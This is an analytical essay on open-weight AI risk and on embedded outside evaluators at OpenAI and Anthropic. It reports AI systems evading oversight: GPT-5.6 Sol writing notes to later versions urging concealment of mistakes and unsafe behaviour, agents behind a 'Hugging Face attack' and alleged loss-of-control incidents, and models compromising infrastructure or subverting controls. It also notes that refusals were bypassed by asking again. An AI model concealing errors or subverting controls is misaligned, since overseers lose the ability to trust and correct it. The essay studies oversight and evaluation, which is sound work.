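### How long a closed model stays ahead

NTIA wanted the government to measure, among other things, the lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. After GPT-3, a comparable open model took more than two years to appear, even though EleutherAI believed the GPT-3 paper had already done nearly all the damage. A comment that NTIA cites put the lag in 2024 at about a year and a half.

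More recent estimates are much shorter. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combine the results of many tests into a single score. For each day of the period, they found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This standard is generous because an open model could count as having caught up even if it was probably still slightly worse. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

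The average gap in scores was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public tests. Closed companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those in the comparison.

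The average lag across many subjects may not hold for a dangerous one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured hacking ability separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

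Safeguards hardly slowed the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI warns that these results do not cover other capabilities, so they do not show how far open models lag in biology. They also do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI did not try every way of improving the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

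The lag has not shrunk steadily since then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits. By October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

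| Source | What it compared | Models or period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment cited by NTIA | Test scores | 2024 | About 18 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
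| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates differ partly because their methods differ. Epoch's three-month average covers the period when the commenter made the longer estimate, so the lag can't have fallen from a year and a half to three months.

A developer that withholds a model today can expect months of protection, which can be valuable to defenders who use the time. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users because open models had closed the gap. That argument is better as a forecast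 than as a description of the models then available.

The lag also depends on what hardware people have. Someone with a rack of specialised chips can run a large open model as soon as it is released, but most people can't. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. A lone amateur may therefore wait longer than a well-funded criminal gang.

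The lag depends on companies such as Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek choosing to publish the strong models they train. One American developer can't lengthen it much by withholding its own weights, but a rule that bound every developer of frontier models might.

### When similar models are already open

OpenAI faced the opposite situation with GPT-OSS in 2025, since several comparable models were already public. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model. They produced versions that didn't refuse requests and were as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

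The altered GPT-OSS did worse than o3 overall. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing GPT-OSS might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

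OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same treatment, which would probably have raised their scores, so the study may exaggerate how much GPT-OSS added. The reassurance about absolute risk depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If that judgement was wrong, GPT-OSS could be about as dangerous as o3 and still add little to what other open models offer. OpenAI was also judging a release it wanted to make, although it deserves credit for testing an altered model instead of only counting how often the original refused.

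Using other open models as the baseline can also let risk accumulate, as Tse and colleagues warn. Each release raises the baseline, so the next developer can publish a slightly more dangerous model and again report a small marginal risk. Ten such releases could take the public from harmless models to dangerous ones without any release failing the test. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

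### Whether a model helps a beginner in the laboratory

Test scores don't show whether a person could carry out the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a RAND study in which, in a simulation, people with access to open models were no better at developing biological weapons than people with only the internet. But a simulation leaves out hands-on work, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when something has gone wrong.

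*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose.

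The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI.

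The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had, by a rough calculation, less than a 50 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against a very large effect, but it is consistent with a moderate effect or none.

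Participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over time, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial neither confirms nor refutes NTIA's 2024 statement about help beyond what the internet offers. It tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice. It also tested beginners working alone for eight weeks, so it provides little evidence about a trained biologist, a team or someone willing to spend years. It did not compare open models with closed ones. But because the safety classifiers were off, it gives some idea of what a beginner could get from an open model of similar strength.

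### Expected deaths and the value of outside research

Greenblatt (2025), who worries most about people losing control of AI, tried to quantify the whole trade-off in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation, "with a lot of uncertainty". The baseline is a world where nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards.

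An expected annual death toll is an average, the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its yearly probability, so most years would pass without a disaster. Greenblatt models the disaster on COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 per cent gives 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or some pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects rare, very large disasters to account for much of the harm, and he adds that one widely reported attack might inspire others, but his inputs still allow a threefold difference in the estimate.

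At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are worth that much. He still thinks publication at this level probably does more good than harm, because he expects open models to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30 per cent. He expects them to do this by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

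Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people, or 1.6 billion of the world's 8 billion. Open models would need to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to make up for 100,000 deaths. But an increase of the same size would add another 100,000 deaths, and nobody can measure an effect that small in either direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could increase the larger risk, for instance by helping more people build more capable AI, so his conclusion rests on his judgement that the research does more good than this does harm.

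A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing the strongest models adds little to their research. Another reader replied that some researchers use models with 70 billion weights and would probably move to larger ones.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for publishing weights, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He expects publication to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He writes that open weights would have substantially smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access. Vetted access could then provide much of the research he values without the deaths he expects from publication.

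### Estimating the harm averted

Withholding the weights prevents roughly h × m × s of harm, where h is the harm per month that open access to the model would cause, m is the number of months until someone publishes an equivalent model, and s is the share of the harm that closed access stops.

The value of h should be a net figure, because open models help defenders too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, finds this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. If Delangue is right about a particular model, h could be negative, in which case withholding the weights would do net harm.

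Two things keep s below 100 per cent, the first of which is misuse through the API. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer can watch for such attacks, but misuse for hacking is harder to detect because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, searching a program for flaws can be legitimate. A developer can reduce the problem by offering the model to only a few organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

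The other limit is theft. If a thief publishes the weights, withholding them no longer gives any protection, but if a government steals them and keeps them secret, the protection is lost only against that government. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance at the start of each month that someone steals and publishes the weights, and that a tenth of the harm would happen through the API anyway. Over four months, the developer can expect about 3.5 months of protection, or 88 per cent of the time, so s is 0.9 × 0.88, or about 80 per cent.

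The table sets h to Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths a year, or about 8,300 a month. The first row adds a four-month lag, and each later row changes one input.

| Case | Expected deaths a month from open access (h) | Months until an equivalent is open (m) | Share stopped (s) | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8,300 | 4 | 80% | 27,000 |
| Open models take longer to catch up | 8,300 | 7 | 80% | 47,000 |
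| More misuse through the API, or easier theft | 8,300 | 4 | 40% | 13,000 |
| Pandemic risk rises by exactly 0.1% a year | 2,500 | 4 | 80% | 8,000 |
| The model gives amateurs a hundredth as much help | 83 | 4 | 80% | 270 |
| An equivalent model is already open | 8,300 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

Varying either the lag or the share stopped changes the answer by a factor of about two, unless an equivalent model is already open, while varying the monthly harm can change it a hundredfold. So once a developer has established that its model is ahead of the open ones, the decision depends mostly on how much the model helps, which is also what evaluators know least about. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that o3, used skilfully, could give amateurs substantial help. The trial by Hong and colleagues makes a very large effect less likely for models of that period but can't show how much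 later models help.

The lag also matters less than it seems because it delays research as well as crime. If an equivalent model becomes public after four months, criminals and scientists who want to study a model of that strength both wait four months. A shorter lag reduces both the harm averted and the research lost, so it doesn't by itself favour releasing or withholding the weights. The exception is research on the withheld model itself. Scientists can't find out whether Astra attacks other people's software by studying GLM-5.3, however similar the two are in ability, so they may never get to do that research.

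The formula also leaves out what defenders do during the lag. AISI describes it as time for them to prepare, using the best closed models, before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose a model would cause 10 units of harm a month. With a four-month lag and s at 80 per cent, withholding it averts 32 units. If the lag also lets defenders make repairs that reduce later harm by a fifth for two years, withholding the model averts another 48 units. If they make no repairs, it mostly postpones the harm.

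## Whether scrutiny on the developer's terms is independent

While a developer keeps its weights private, outside scientists can study the model only if the developer lets them. The developer can choose which scientists to admit, decide which records they see and ask for changes before they publish. Supporters of open weights see this as the main weakness of vetted access, because a company could invite outsiders in and steer them away from whatever it wants to hide. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using outside assessors, but assessors who see only what the company wants to show offer little such protection.

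The first demands for independence were modest. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*. People who tested a company's model for flaws risked losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the terms of service. The letter asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and to let independent reviewers help decide which researchers should have protected accounts. These promises would have helped people who tested models from outside, but would not have let them see how a company trained its models or used them in-house.

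### What the companies promised and agreed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which later sent a team into OpenAI, specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals.

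Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access, which several security specialists discussed in Global Security Mag.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will investigate whether models secretly try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training.

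The terms in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. They also come from press reports, including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A dash marks a term these sources don't mention.

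| Programme | Staff and duration | Material open to them | Contact with employees | Publication and redaction | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September pledges | – | Training, evaluation and deployment, much as an employee would see them | Like an employee's | – | – |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Employee-level access | – | – | – |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Led by Faculty | Training, and how Anthropic builds and deploys models | May speak with staff | – | Anthropic pays |
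| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Relevant code and data, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and versions saved during training | People OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest names | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | – |
| OpenAI and METR | – | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | – |
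| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can explain the material | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Transluce is unpaid; OpenAI provides computing and equipment |
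| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | Model internals during training | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings | – |

### Who chooses the question

OpenAI's agreements give evaluators more access than they usually had before, when many got a week or less with a nearly finished model. The agreements still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step.

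METR had asked for much more in October. Its proposal was meant to be a comprehensive way to find the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR wanted outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. After an incident, METR would also read the transcripts, interview employees and examine whether training conditions had encouraged the behaviour.

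OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to a narrower assessment. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and change its experiments as it learns more, so it does more than run tests OpenAI designed. But under the first agreement it can't investigate another run, even if its findings give it reason to. The two sides had a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour, but had not settled its scope.

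None of the four teams is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi considers such checks the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. They matter because a company can have good tests and still ignore the results. In its principles, Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions. OpenAI has offered Transluce information on how test results affect releases, but only as part of a follow-up planned for early 2027.

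Apollo prefers to have the developer state its safety claims so that evaluators can try to prove them wrong. At OpenAI there are four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting controls.
- Strong tests do not bring such behaviour out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims make it harder for a company to pass with vague assurances, but a problem that no claim covers may go unexamined. Outside scientists can also test the claims only as far as their access allows.

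By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the terms of Apollo's safety assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a mischaracterisation of the initial access and accused him of trying to influence ongoing talks. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and wrote that the access was insufficient to assess the agreed claims.

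One OpenAI employee was more specific, saying that the "part" was the full training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). If so, Apollo could learn a great deal about the first claim but little about the third, because training records don't show what OpenAI's staff later used the model for or how it behaved.

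An example with invented numbers shows why scope matters so much when evaluators find nothing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's models have a serious hidden problem, and that evaluators who can look everywhere would find it 80 per cent of the time. If they look everywhere and find nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 5 per cent. If they can look in only a quarter of the places where it might be, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a problem only to about 17 per cent. A company that knows where the problem is can keep evaluators away from it, and a clean report then gives the public no evidence about whether the problem exists. Narrow scope does not make a problem that evaluators do find any less real.

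Evaluators are also limited by time and staff, even when a company gives them generous access. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people could not audit a frontier AI company. He said they would have to read internal risk reviews, incident reports and training records while designing their own tests, and would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was more enthusiastic and hoped employee-level access would become standard.

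### Who may talk to whom

Employees can tell an evaluator which test nobody trusts, or which incident was worse than the official documents suggest. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an assessor can't see what employees say to one another before they write an official report.

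OpenAI chooses which people at the company Apollo may speak to. If anyone else there approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision would therefore be unable to discuss it with the evaluators without the company knowing, which is likely to discourage the people with the most awkward things to say.

OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers makes this worse. They were fired ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outsiders investigating the attack on Hugging Face. All three now accuse OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and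 asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees afraid to share information. The three are in a dispute with their former employer, so they are not neutral witnesses, but they had inside knowledge of these arrangements.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Some control is reasonable, since employees know trade secrets and security details that have nothing to do with the evaluation. A company could protect these by telling evaluators which subjects are off limits, and still let employees approach evaluators in confidence about everything else.

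### Who decides what the public reads

Evaluators who work inside a company will see confidential material, so some review before publication is hard to avoid. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or redact Apollo's reports, simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may still withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and it may redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion.

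The ban on redacting bad news is valuable, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows it. The transcript that would embarrass a company most may also reveal how it trains its models, so the company could give an acceptable reason for removing it. The evaluators' best protection is the right to describe what is missing. Apollo, which calls this "meta-transparency", can explain how redactions affected its conclusions and list questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the results. Readers can then see whether the evaluators found nothing wrong or couldn't tell.

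In addition, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule prevents a careless remark from becoming a public accusation, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish spoken statements that might contradict the company's documents.

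Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about the models that outsiders are least able to test. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee. The evaluators can therefore appeal to someone other than the managers they are assessing, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

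Even an arrangement without payment can give the company some influence over the wording. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can judge how much weight to give the summary. It also stated that it had not assessed whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals, so the review can't fairly be cited as a general endorsement.

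### Money and the next invitation

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation. The two firms have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose more than a single contract if it published a harsh report on Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled the standards for funding, and has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

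Goodfire's position raises a similar doubt about independence. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help with interpretability may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that is a different service from telling the public whether they are safe.

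Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict. But it hopes for a longer assessment with broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether that happens. Any evaluator who depends on the next invitation has a reason to be tactful. Apollo complained publicly despite this pressure, which it could do because its agreement lets it talk about its limits. A less well-known organisation might have found it harder to take that risk.

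### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what a short visit can achieve. The team was two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first let them work on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

In that time the team established most of what the public knows about the agents' side of the attack, including how many agents took part and what they were probably trying to do. It published its report about six weeks after the attack, and some of the findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. So outside scrutiny on a company's terms can produce more than the company's own version of events.

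But the team could not read all the evidence, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each one. The team relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and admits in its report that these have much worse judgement and are much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

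This affects some of the findings more than others. A program can count messages reliably, and a person can check the count. The agents' motive is harder to establish because it depends on interpreting a very large number of transcripts, and a summary that omits an important exchange could change the answer. To find out what in the training caused this behavior, the team would also have needed the training records and experiments that METR asked for in October.

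More days would have solved only part of the problem. Greenblatt said that researchers lack good methods for understanding what a large group of agents is doing and why. Even an evaluator with unlimited access would have had that difficulty, as would OpenAI's own staff.

The visit also covered only one incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet. If it is even partly right, an investigator the company invites to examine one well-known failure will not learn how typical it was.

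### Rules that could take the choice from the company

Evaluators can set some rules themselves, although the industry has not settled the norms for embedded work, as OpenAI says. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare a six-week visit with a four-month one and see who had paid, who had chosen the staff and what the company had removed.

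AEF-1 can't require a company to give outside evaluators access. Its influence depends on evaluators refusing to work under conditions that don't meet the standard, and a company can respond to a refusal by inviting a less demanding evaluator. The standard would have more force if governments or large customers ignored assessments that did not meet it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence puts some political pressure on the six technology companies that signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and thinks the agreements could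 plausibly satisfy the Accord while falling well short of the pledge. If so, the Accord may have given OpenAI a commitment that is easier to meet than the pledge.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits by law from 2028. Their independence depends on who appoints the auditor, who sets the questions, and what happens if the company withholds a document. Listed companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, but laws and professional standards determine what those auditors must examine. Bank examiners are more independent because they work for the regulator. AI evaluation has few agreed procedures like those for financial audits or bank examinations, so an early audit could meet the legal requirement and still miss the most important risks.

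Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against leaving safety evaluation to the state, saying that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. The argument has some merit, since experienced evaluators are scarce and companies can pay them more. But Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its filters off and published unwelcome results, so a government body can acquire the necessary skill. A government could also hire organisations such as METR or Apollo and give them legal authority to demand records. The same people would then do the work, but the company could not narrow their assignment halfway through.

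### What open weights would change

Publishing the weights would remove many of these controls. Nobody would need OpenAI's approval to join a team, and the company could not redact a paper about experiments others ran on their own computers. Critics could test the model for as long as they liked, and a developer could not punish them by closing their accounts. For questions about how a finished model behaves, testing published weights is more independent than any arrangement in the table.

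Much of what embedded evaluators want to see happens before there is a finished model to publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on company procedures that can't be learned from the weights, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how people respond to an alarm.

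According to UA.News, OpenAI reported an example from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, during which the model started writing notes to later versions of itself that recommended concealing mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone with the finished weights might find traces of this tendency, but would not have the notes or know when they first appeared. If a developer also published versions saved during training, outsiders could study how a tendency grew, but only after the training was over.

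A model's behavior also depends on how the company runs it. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the set-up used in ChatGPT. Scientists who downloaded such a model and ran it in an ordinary chat program might therefore see almost nothing wrong. They could reproduce the dangerous conditions only if the company disclosed them.

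Embedded evaluators and independent scientists with open weights could partly check each other's work. An evaluator inside the company might learn which conditions bring out a dangerous behaviour, and scientists with the weights could then confirm the result without the company's permission. Transluce's public findings will all concern released models, so scientists could check them this way if OpenAI ever published those models' weights. They could not check findings about internal-only models, which Transluce can give only to OpenAI's committee.
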